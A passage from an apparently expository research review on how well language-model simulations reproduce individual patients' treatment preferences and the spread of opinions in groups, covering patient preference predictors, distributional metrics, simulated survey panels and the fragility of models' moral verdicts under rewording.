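A copy that outperforms a relative may therefore have met only a low standard. Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data on 1,811 participants in the same Swiss survey to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. They trained conventional machine-learning models rather than a language model. One used only demographic data, another information a hospital is likely to have on record, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. They repeatedly trained the models on four fifths of the participants and tested them on the rest.

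All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best scored 70.6%. In the sample that Meier and colleagues analysed, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would score roughly 63%, about seven points below the best model. Even the demographic model was more accurate than the partners, so a model could outperform them without information about anyone's personal values.

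The models also had an advantage because they had learned from hundreds of other people's answers to the same question. A husband who has never seen the survey doesn't know how common it is to want resuscitation. If Starke and colleagues counted "no idea" as a wrong answer, the models also gained some accuracy by always guessing.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026, *Value in Health*) compares a language model with surrogates less directly. The researchers showed GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between two treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Most of the models that Dickerson and colleagues tested on kidney patients gained little or no accuracy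 from twenty sample choices.

Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as comparable to that of surrogates, but the patients were synthetic. An earlier conference abstract on what appears to be the same work, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, reports that the researchers generated 50 of them from real choices about cancer care. Each answered 48 questions about treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. No relative tried to predict those answers, and there is no reason to think they were as hard to predict as a real person's wishes about life support.

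The synthetic patients may also have been too alike to test personalisation. A follow-up from the same group, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, describes the accuracy of about 70% as a result for *average* choices, based on data in which preferences varied little.

### The dispute over personalised predictors

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a more careful version of the rule from opinion polls. Researchers would survey a large population about hypothetical treatments, then use the results to predict a patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, gender and religion. Critics objected that this would base a patient's treatment on other people's values.

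Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, blog posts and questionnaire answers, and then ask it what the patient would want. The model could also estimate how strong the patient's preferences were and how much say they would want their family to have.

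The case for personalised predictors of patients' preferences begins with the problems of relying on surrogates. Surrogates are often wrong and often find the responsibility agonising, and some patients have none. Earp and colleagues argued that because surrogates' accuracy seems to be close to chance, a personalised predictor would need to be only somewhat better to be useful. That understates surrogates' accuracy and sets the wrong test. If a simple population rule already does as well as relatives, a model that reads someone's emails should have to beat that rule. It might not, since in the Megastudy by Peng and colleagues, copies given hundreds of a person's answers were hardly more accurate than copies given demographics.

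The philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani doubts that a personalised predictor could ever be worth using. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), she imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and will be completely paralysed if she survives. If Alice had messaged a friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and attached to a machine, a model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But the model would be unnecessary, because her family could read the message themselves. They would also see that it was recent, serious and part of a long conversation, which is context that fine-tuning discards.

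If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns from its original training data. Those patterns come from other people, so the answer will be no more personal than a population predictor's. But it will look personal, and her family will have no reliable way to tell the difference.

Marchegiani thinks mixed evidence is the most realistic case. Suppose Alice long belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and often repeated this view to her family, but recently told a close friend that she was having doubts. A model trained on all her messages is likely to reproduce the older view because it occurs more often. Marchegiani would prefer a search tool that finds Alice's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with dates and sources, so that her family and doctors can weigh them. This would expose more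 of Alice's private life and leave the hard decision to her family.

The argument is persuasive about statements that can be quoted, but personal evidence need not be quotable. Suppose a woman has made twenty choices between pairs of kidney patients. No single choice shows what she would do with a new pair, but a small network trained on all twenty predicts her next choices well. A search tool would return the twenty choices and leave her family to find the pattern. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews also improved predictions, even of answers that participants had neither stated nor clearly implied.

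A model probably does interpret such indirect clues by drawing on what it has learned about other people, as Marchegiani could object, but the same objection applies to her search tool. Her example of its output lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and Alice's remark that faith is a big part of who she is as a sign that she might want it. Neither mentions life support, so somebody has to infer what they imply, and the tool leaves this to relatives, who have a poor record at such inferences. Researchers could compare the two proposals by giving some surrogates the patient's statements, some a model's prediction and some both.

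Marchegiani also disputes the evidence that language models can make such predictions. She and her opponents both cite the 2024 version of the study by Park and colleagues, and both treat its figure of about 85% as the share of answers that the copies got right, when it is a normalised accuracy. She is right that those copies had an interview in their prompt, whereas the proposed predictor would be fine-tuned on years of messages, which might not fit in a prompt. But her own search tool could solve this problem by selecting only the few relevant passages.

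In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, published a month before Marchegiani's article, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer earlier critics who raised similar worries. One worry was that a fine-tuned model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. They reply that this depends on technical choices, such as how heavily the training weights the patient's own material, and that only experiments can show how often it happens. They add that nobody can verify any method on the patients for whom it matters most, because those who die can't confirm the decision and those who recover may have changed their minds. They propose testing relatives and predictors on the same hypothetical scenarios and, where possible, on people who are about to lose the capacity to decide.

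### Whether a correct prediction is enough

Some critics say that a predictor could correctly predict a patient's choice and still fail to respect him, because its prediction might not be based on his reasons. Earp and colleagues give the example of John, who wrote in an email in 1990 that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father was after a stroke. A population rule would also predict that John would refuse treatment, but it would have made the same prediction if he had never written the email.

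Earp and colleagues doubt that reasons matter so much here. If a grandfather doesn't want treatment when his chance of a full recovery is below 25%, knowing this helps even if nobody knows why. They also point out that a language model can offer reasons, such as John's email, which his family can check.

The family can check that John wrote the email, but not that the prediction depended on it, since a model can produce a plausible justification for an answer it reached in another way. Researchers could test this dependence by removing the email and similar passages from the model's data and asking again. If the prediction stays the same, the email was not needed to produce it. This test would take little compute for a model with John's emails in its prompt, but a fine-tuned model would need retraining each time.

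A deeper objection is that even a well-understood preference is not a decision. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a person who signs an advance directive is making a choice, not just leaving evidence of what she would choose. A prediction from her emails may be accurate, but she never authorised anyone to act on it. Funer and Hempeler therefore want more effort to go into helping people write directives, with predictors as a fallback. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, and that explicit instructions should come first.

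*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. Accuracy tests can only address the factual question. Even if a copy predicted every one of John's choices, that wouldn't settle whether it should make any of them for him.

Some surrogates reject the moral claim too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, without trying to predict the patient's choice. The 68% figure therefore measures how well surrogates predict when a researcher asks them to. Their actual decisions may match the patient's wishes less often, for reasons unrelated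 to how well they know the patient.

### Asking experts, and asking the person

People who know the target can also judge the copy's answers. In an early experiment of this kind, published in 2023, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and two colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, 25 experts on Dennett's work saw his answer mixed in with four from the model and tried to pick out his. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. On two questions, they chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

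Earp and colleagues cite this model as evidence that a fine-tuned copy can answer new questions convincingly, but they acknowledge that it concerns a person's style of writing and argument, not his medical preferences. An answer can sound like Dennett but reach a conclusion he would reject. An expert may also spot a machine's answer from an awkward phrase even when it states his exact position. To test values, researchers would need to remove the style, for example by reducing every answer to a plain statement of its position, and then ask the experts which positions Dennett holds.

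The person whose values are being reproduced might seem to be the best judge of the result. In one proposal that Earp and colleagues discuss, a predictor would draft a person's advance directive while she can still approve or change it. Her approval would turn the prediction into a decision, which would answer much of Funer and Hempeler's objection. The share of the predictor's answers that she accepts would also be a convenient score.

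That score could be badly inflated. A language model usually gives fluent reasons for its answer, and a woman who has never thought about feeding tubes may find them convincing whatever the answer is. Accepting a draft is also easier than writing her own. If she forms her preference when somebody asks, the draft may shape it, and she will then sincerely endorse an answer she would not have given without the draft.

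A controlled test could measure this effect. Suppose the copy answers 20 questions about treatment. The woman sees its real answers to ten of them, chosen at random, and equally well-written arguments for the opposite choice on the other ten. If she accepts nine of the real answers and one of the reversed ones, her approval is good evidence that the copy knows her views. If she accepts nine and seven, it mostly shows that she is easy to persuade. Researchers could also ask her the questions before she sees any drafts, and again some weeks later, when she has forgotten the wording. If a draft changes her mind, it may have improved her judgment, but the copy has then influenced her values, so her approval can't show that it had reproduced them.

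Relatives may be just as easy to persuade. Marchegiani warns that a predictor trained on a patient's messages could produce a plea in the patient's voice, asking her family to let her die or to keep her alive. The family would recognise her turns of phrase and might take them as proof that the wish was hers, even though a model can learn how someone writes from messages that never mention illness. Marchegiani suggests having a second model restate the answer in neutral language. This would also make sense in any study that asks relatives whether a copy has reproduced someone's values.

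## Matching the spread of values in a group

Members of a group disagree, so no single answer represents the whole group. In the earlier example of a 60–40 split, a model that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a random member 60% of the time, while one that reproduces the split agrees only 52% of the time. A test that counts agreement thus rewards a model for leaving out the 40% in the minority. Researchers who want to copy a group therefore compare the distribution of the model's answers with that of the group's answers.

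### Two measures of distance

*Total variation* is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of the group and the model that choose option $k$, then

$$\text{total variation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

*Earth mover's distance* also counts how far the answers would have to move. It treats the two distributions as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to reshape one into the other. For $K$ options in a fixed order, one step apart,

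$$\text{earth mover's distance} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares that choose option $k$ or an earlier one. With only two options, both measures equal the gap that Russo and colleagues calculated for Reddit dilemmas.

The table compares four models with a group that answers an item with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

| | Answers, in % | Agreement with a random member | Total variation | Earth mover's distance |
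|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 30, 40, 20, 10 | 29% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 30, 30, 20, 20 | 27% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Even spread | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Always "strongly agree" | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 40% | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Models A and B each misplace a tenth of the answers, so they have the same total variation distance from the group. But A moves those answers only one step, from strong to mild agreement, while B moves them three steps, to strong disagreement. The model that always strongly agrees has the best agreement rate but is the furthest from the group on both distances.

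Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, chose earth mover's distance because it accounts for the order of the options. They divide it by the largest possible distance, $K-1$, and subtract the result from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. By this formula, model A scores 0.97 and model B 0.90. An even spread, which requires no knowledge of the group, scores 0.83, and the model that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.67.

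High scores on this scale can therefore mean very little. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.79 for 92,710 personas matched to 45 demographic groups. It counts a scaled distance below 0.4 as moderate alignment and a distance below 0.2 as high alignment. About 90% of the questions met the looser threshold, and fewer than 60% met the stricter one. In the example above, always answering "strongly agree" would meet the looser threshold, and an even spread of answers would meet the stricter one. Real groups divide in other ways, so we can't tell how many of the 90% such crude models would also match, but the paper's results need to be compared with theirs.

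### When every item matches but the people don't

A model can match the spread of a group's answers to every question and still be wrong about which opinions the same people tend to hold. Suppose two groups of 100 people each vote on a wealth tax and on assisted dying.

| | Yes to both | Yes to the tax only | Yes to assisted dying only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
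| Second group | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

In each group, 50 of the 100 people support each proposal, so the groups don't differ on either item alone. But the two answers correlate at +0.6 in the first group and −0.6 in the second. A party that promised both policies would fully satisfy 40 people in the first group and only 10 in the second. A model that chose each answer by coin toss would match both groups on each item, but would produce about 25 people with each of the four combinations of answers.

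Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested how well models match a group's answers to single questions and the links between its answers to different questions. They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, in two ways. They gave Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, a persona in its prompt, and they used OpinionGPT, which other researchers had fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. Fine-tuning came closer to people's answers on single questions and personas came slightly closer on the links, but neither method reproduced the human pattern of links.

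That test was coarser than the example with two votes because Williams and colleagues correlated the averages of the ten groups. The test measured whether groups that score high on one question also score high on another, but it does not show whether the same people hold both opinions.

### The first studies and what changed

In *Out of One, Many* (2022, journal version 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues popularized the idea of simulating a population with a language model. They gave GPT-3 short backstories based on real participants in US surveys and called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, which has 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 US groups. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues released GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions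 and answers by country.

Tests with both datasets found models that gave almost no weight to opinions many people hold. One OpenAI model in the OpinionQA tests gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Durmus and colleagues asked an Anthropic model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. About 31% of Russian respondents had chosen the first answer and 42.1% the second. The model almost entirely left out the more common answer, apparently because it relied on a stereotype.

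These early figures came from the probabilities a model gives to each answer letter, which are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared this method with asking the model to write 30 answers in a row or state the percentages directly. Models could often describe a group's opinions correctly even when their sampled answers didn't match that description, which the paper calls the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Some later studies, such as *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), therefore ask for percentages. Others use much more detailed personas instead of demographic labels, and examine how answers to different questions are related instead of looking at each question separately.

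### Eight distortions in a simulated sample

Park and colleagues checked how well their copies collectively represented the whole sample of 1,052 people. They calculated eight measures for copies built only from demographics and for the combined copies, which were built from interviews and survey answers. The first six measures use the General Social Survey, the seventh uses five psychology experiments, and the eighth uses the games played for money.

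| Distortion and how it is measured | Demographic copies | Combined copies | People | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased averages: difference from people's average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Too little variety: spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distorted distributions: earth mover's distance, in answer steps | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
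| Exaggerated links: average strength of the correlation between two items | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Collapse onto one dimension: share of the variation along the main dimension | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Ideological sorting: average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Inflated experimental effects: median size relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
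| Hyper-rationality: lean towards the most profitable choice in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

Richer personas reduced seven of the distortions by roughly half. Hyper-rationality did not improve, which fits with the same personas failing to predict individuals' choices in the games. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on other participants' answers closed a median of 69% of the gaps. In the games, the fine-tuned copies still erred, but in the opposite direction, giving too much to others. When the personas contained only demographics, fine-tuning closed a median of 28% of the gaps.

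The remaining error is still large enough to mislead researchers. The combined copies' attitudes follow their ideology much more closely than people's do, so a researcher who relied on them would think the public more polarised than it is. The problem is worse in the experiments, because the number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Someone who planned a study around effects inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people required.

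Low distortion can be a sign of noisy answers. Of the five kinds of copies, those built from short self-descriptions had the weakest correlations between items, so they came closest to people on that measure. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, because these copies were also the least accurate about individuals. Random answers weaken every correlation, which can make a copy seem less dogmatic.

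### Noise that passes for diversity

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* is mainly about the effect of noise. The researchers gave three models demographic personas that included party and ideology, then compared the results with three US surveys. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' opinions as in people's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers queried in October 2026, gave the most extreme results. This may be partly because it answered all the questions at once, while the other two models answered them separately.

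Developers usually respond by making the model's output more random, telling it that real people hold mixed views, or adding backstories. With Qwen3.8-27B, these remedies weakened the links but also made the simulated people unstable, with retest reliability only 33% to 59% of the human level. Real people's answers moved from one side of the scale to the other 8.1% of the time over ten days, compared with 14.9% to 18.1% for the simulated people. Researchers who surveyed the simulated people twice would therefore find a shift in opinion that never happened.

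The researchers propose giving each simulated person lasting individual traits. They randomly draw a level of interest in politics, priorities among six basic values, and departures from the party line on particular issues, and write these into the persona. They then make each persona's answers more consistent and adjust the totals to match survey results for each party. On the survey they used to develop the method, the links between Qwen's answers on unrelated issues fell to 1.1 times the human strength, and reliability was 95% of the human level. The overall pattern of correlations still differed more from the human pattern than two samples of real people differ from each other.

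### Repeatable answers that are still wrong

A copy can give stable answers without being faithful. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested 37 models on a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about their work and their attitudes to change. Each model received 11 facts, such as age, role and sector, about each of 100 employees and answered 68 questions as that person. Thirty-one of the models answered repeatedly for the same 30 people, and 23 of them had a retest reliability of at least 0.78, the figure for humans in published studies.

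GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the most repeatable models but ranked near the bottom for faithfulness, scoring 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combined how well a model reproduced the distribution of answers, the links between items, the differences between demographic groups and two other properties of the data. Every time, both models greatly exaggerated the correlations between positive attitudes to change and engagement, and between engagement and performance.

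The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. The real answers of the same 100 employees, compared with the full sample in the same way, scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical generator with no language model, scored 0.82. It estimates how often people give each answer and how strongly the answers correlate, then produces random questionnaires with the same properties. It had the advantage of being fitted to the other 163 employees' answers to the same questions, and it can't be used without survey data. But it used no information about the 100 employees it was supposed to represent, so a score of about 0.8 doesn't require any.

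Plausible-looking answers are also weak evidence. Argyle and colleagues found that human judges thought people had written 61.2% of GPT-3's four-word descriptions of party supporters and 61.7% of the real ones. Simulated answers are much easier to detect in a whole questionnaire. In the Lithuanian study, a simple classifier given one real and one simulated questionnaire could pick out the simulated one about 99% of the time for a typical model. The models used a narrower range of the scale than people did and treated separate aspects of work as if they were one. The Lithuanian results come from one small survey about jobs, and other weightings of the score put the best model ahead of the generator.

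### Ranking 140 values against one another

In a survey, people can rate everything as important. A *Q-sort* makes them prioritize by having them sort statements into columns of fixed size. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 statements about values into nine columns, with only eight statements allowed in each of the highest and lowest columns. Twelve models ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same columns. They didn't tell the models whom to represent, so the study compares the models' default priorities with people's priorities.

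The human sorts fell into three viewpoints. The largest, with 22 people, put empathy and protection from harm first. Another eight people stressed civic decency, and five stressed liberty and accountability. No model's average ranking was close to any of these viewpoints. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking in each setting with the nearest viewpoint, and found a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33.

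Their main measure compares structures, meaning which statements tend to rise and fall together from one sort to the next. A perfect match would score 1. Here too, repeatable rankings were not necessarily faithful. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ranking every time (a correlation of 0.997 between runs at the lower setting) but scored only 0.07. GPT-5.1 was far less repeatable, with a correlation of 0.47, but its score of 0.37 was the highest of any model.

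The structure scores are hard to interpret, though. The human structure comes from differences between 35 people, while a model's structure comes from differences between its repeated runs. There is no obvious reason why a model's random variation should resemble human disagreement. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking every time, so they received no score. Ranking 140 statements in one response may also be too difficult to reveal stable priorities in some models. Rewording the prompt for GPT-5.1 produced average rankings that correlated at only 0.10 and 0.30 with the originals.

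### One model or many simulated members

A single ranking can't represent three viewpoints. Averaging the 35 sorts would produce a ranking that mostly follows the largest viewpoint and might not match anyone's. A developer could instead have one model describe how the group divides, or simulate each member separately and count their answers.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, favours the single description. In CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a group's demographic profile and its answers to some questions (for example, 70% find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable). The model then predicts the percentages for a new question, such as one about bonds with chatbots. CIP describes the test but doesn't give results for any model.

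*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. Doudkin simulated panels of 500 people, each described by four demographic facts, and gave them published survey questions that allow several answers. The main analysis covers US questions about media use and life events and a German question about the country's most important problems. In nine pairings of a model with a survey, he also asked the same model, without personas, what percentage of the population would choose each option. The direct estimates were closer to the real percentages in all nine pairings, with an average error of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 12.4 for the panels.

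The panels did badly because no member chose 66 of the 128 options offered across 11 runs. For example, 22.1% of real Americans had been to an emergency room, but in two of the five models no simulated American had. The models gave each member the most typical answer for someone like them, and for almost everyone that answer is that they haven't been to an emergency room. When Doudkin instead asked each simulated member how likely they were to choose each option, every option received some share and the average error fell to 5.3 points. This was slightly better than the direct question overall, but the direct question was beaten in only four of the nine pairings.

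Doudkin discloses that he works for a company with a commercial interest in simulated panels, although his results count against the usual way of testing them. His personas also contained very little detail, and many of the questions concern events and habits, not values. Panels built from interviews might do better.

On this evidence, one model is the better choice for estimating what share of a group holds an opinion. Simulated members are still needed to find out which opinions tend to be held by the same people, or to try out a discussion between them. They also make a group decision easier to inspect. If 100 simulated members vote, anyone can see how many dissented and change the voting rule, whereas a single model that outputs the group's decision has weighed the minority in a way nobody can check. But developers should not average the members' answers. When the Lithuanian study averaged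 its 37 models' answers for each employee, the result scored 0.56, lower than any single model.

### Who belongs to the group

Every comparison also depends on who counts as a member of the group. Williams and colleagues define liberals as people who place themselves at 1 to 3 on a ten-point scale from left to right, and conservatives as those at 8 to 10, which leaves out anyone from 4 to 7. They count people born in or before 1980 as old, including people of about 40, because the Reddit forum used to train that part of OpinionGPT does so. The German part of OpinionGPT was trained on posts from an English-named forum for questions to Germans, while the Germans in the test were survey respondents. A mismatch could therefore come from the model or from comparing different people.

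A model can also match a broad group overall while being wrong about the smaller groups inside it. Suppose half of a town's residents are young and 90% of them support a new mosque, while 30% of the older half do. Overall support is 60%. A model that predicts 60% support in each half matches the overall figure exactly but is off by 30 percentage points for both halves.

Doudkin found something similar in real data. He calculated the answers of three narrow US demographic groups for which no results had been published. Using the national percentages to predict these groups' answers gave an average error of 7.0 points, compared with 7.5 for the direct question and 7.7 for the better of the two panel methods. The national results had hidden this weakness, because a model that ignores the persona and gives national figures does well on a national test.

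In further tests on 30 other groups, the models were fairly good at predicting which groups would choose an option more often, but tended to overestimate or underestimate its overall popularity. Correcting the estimate for each option with real answers from a single group reduced Gemini 3.7 Flash's average error on the remaining groups from 5.1 to 3.5 points, compared with 4.9 points from using national figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 needed answers from about five groups to do better than the national figures. Doudkin designed this analysis after seeing the first results, so it needs repeating on new surveys, but it suggests that a small amount of real data from the right people may help more than a longer demographic description.

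### Why a matching distribution doesn't reproduce anyone

Measures of a group as a whole can't detect whether each copy matches the right person. Suppose a developer has perfect copies of 100 people and then mixes up the names, so that each person's complete set of answers goes to somebody else. The distribution of answers to each item, the links between items, and every other measure of the group as a whole stay the same. But on a question that divides the group 60 to 40, a copy now agrees with the person it is named after only about 52% of the time.

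The successful methods in this literature generally reproduce a group's spread of answers without reproducing those of any individual. The Gaussian copula produces questionnaires that a classifier can't tell from real ones, but none of them corresponds to a real person. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* improves its simulated public by inventing quirks at random, without using the answers of the people whose demographics it borrows. Its researchers state that the personas do not match individual respondents. Argyle and colleagues gave the same warning about silicon samples in 2022.

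Methods that simulate a group well can simulate its individuals badly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used a South Korean survey from May 2020, in which 1,466 people judged the accuracy of 36 claims about Covid-19, half of them false. They scored each person on how much more that person believed the true claims than the false ones. Some methods used the answers of 74 people as examples or training data, and all were tested on the other 1,392. The table compares the simulated scores with the real ones, first as distributions and then person by person.

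| Method | Earth mover's distance | Correlation with the person's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with all claims at once | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt with one claim at a time | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims at once, with five people's answers as examples | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| One claim at a time, with the same kind of examples | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned model that writes its answers | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned model that picks from the answer options | 0.17 | 0.37 |

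Giving the first method five examples brought its distribution much closer to the real one but barely helped it tell individuals apart. Asking about one claim at a time, without examples, gave a distribution twice as far from the real one but a much higher correlation with individuals. One fine-tuned model was best on both measures, so the two goals don't always conflict, but its correlation of 0.37 with individuals is modest given how closely it matched the group's distribution.

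Researchers can test whether AI copies capture information about individuals by pairing the copies with the wrong people, as Ahn, Mao and Lee did with the Megastudy. If the copies match their own people no better than they match strangers with the same demographics, they reproduce the group but not the individuals in it. The test requires each person's answers, so it can't be run with published percentages alone.

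## Consistency when the wording or context changes

Most scores so far come from asking each question in only one wording. Suppose a copy matches a woman's answers on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items. A researcher then rewords the items without changing their meaning, and 20 of the copy's answers reverse. If 15 of those 20 answers originally matched hers, the copy loses 15 matches and gains 5, so its score falls to 70. Whether the copy matched her on those 20 items depended on which wording the researcher used.

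A copy's *flip rate* $f$ is the share of its answers to two-option items that change when only the wording, order or framing does. If the person being copied would answer both versions of each item the same way, the copy's average score across the two versions cannot exceed $1 - f/2$. However, people often answer the two versions differently.

Researchers use four kinds of test. From one version of a question to the next, they change:

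- nothing, so that any difference in the answer comes from randomness in the model;
- the phrasing, or the order, labels or format of the options;
- the narrator or the framing, for example by telling a quarrel in the third person;
- the topic or task, to find out whether a resemblance in one area extends to another.

If a copy's answers vary between identical runs, averaging several runs is an easy fix. It is harder to fix a copy that resembles its target only on the topics its developers tested.

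### Repeated prompts and small edits

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum that Russo and colleagues had used. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in 11 ways. Four other models then gave 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten posts, blaming the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or giving no verdict. A flip is a verdict that differs from the one the model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

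The last three rows of the table come from a smaller test on 100 original posts, in which only the instructions to the model changed.

| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three identical runs did not all agree) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Small edit to the text | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Added persuasive remark | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
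| Different narrator | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system message | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| No instructions, free-form reply | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

The small edits, which removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one, probably have a slight effect on the models' verdicts. After these edits, 7.5% of verdicts flipped. van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this largely to noise, because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of the unchanged posts. But the 8.3% overstates how many flips noise would cause, because three runs have more chances to disagree than a single new run has to depart from the usual verdict. If a model departs from its usual verdict once in 100 runs, three runs will disagree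 about 3% of the time, while a single new run will depart only 1% of the time. For a model that wavers between two verdicts, the flip rate expected from noise is between a third and two thirds of the published disagreement rate, or roughly 3% to 6% on average. The effect of the edits is clearest in GPT-4.1, where noise should flip at most about 2.6% of verdicts.

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral choices were also highly sensitive to changes in the answer options as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

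A small shift matters most when researchers compare groups whose answers are close together. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options and asked for either an option's number or its text. They compared the resulting shifts with the spread of opinion between 15 countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring answers to a four-option question are 0.33 apart, so a model would move by 0.114 if it shifted one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions.

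The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114. A study that finds a model's opinions closer to Germany's than to Japan's might therefore reach the opposite conclusion if it listed the options in reverse order. That threshold suits claims about countries but is stricter than many tests of individuals need, since two people can differ far more than two national averages do. Khan and colleagues did not measure how much the same format changes would shift people's answers.

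The number of options can also determine the result. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues also found a ranking when they asked it to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time. A copy tested only on forced choices could therefore appear to have priorities that it would not express if given a neutral option.

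### A different narrator or a different story

Models changed their verdicts about three times as often when the narrator changed as when the post received small edits. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models changed 27.3% of their verdicts when a post was rewritten as a third-person story and 21.3% when it was rewritten as a more neutral first-person account. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after small edits but changed with the narrator. The rewrites also removed the forum's jargon, and each format had its own evaluation prompt, so the change of narrator may not explain the whole effect.

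Changes to the instructions were at least as disruptive, although they added no information about the dilemma. The 55% figure for free-form replies is hard to interpret because about a fifth of those replies gave no verdict, and two people who sorted a sample of the replies into the five categories agreed on only 66% of the sample.

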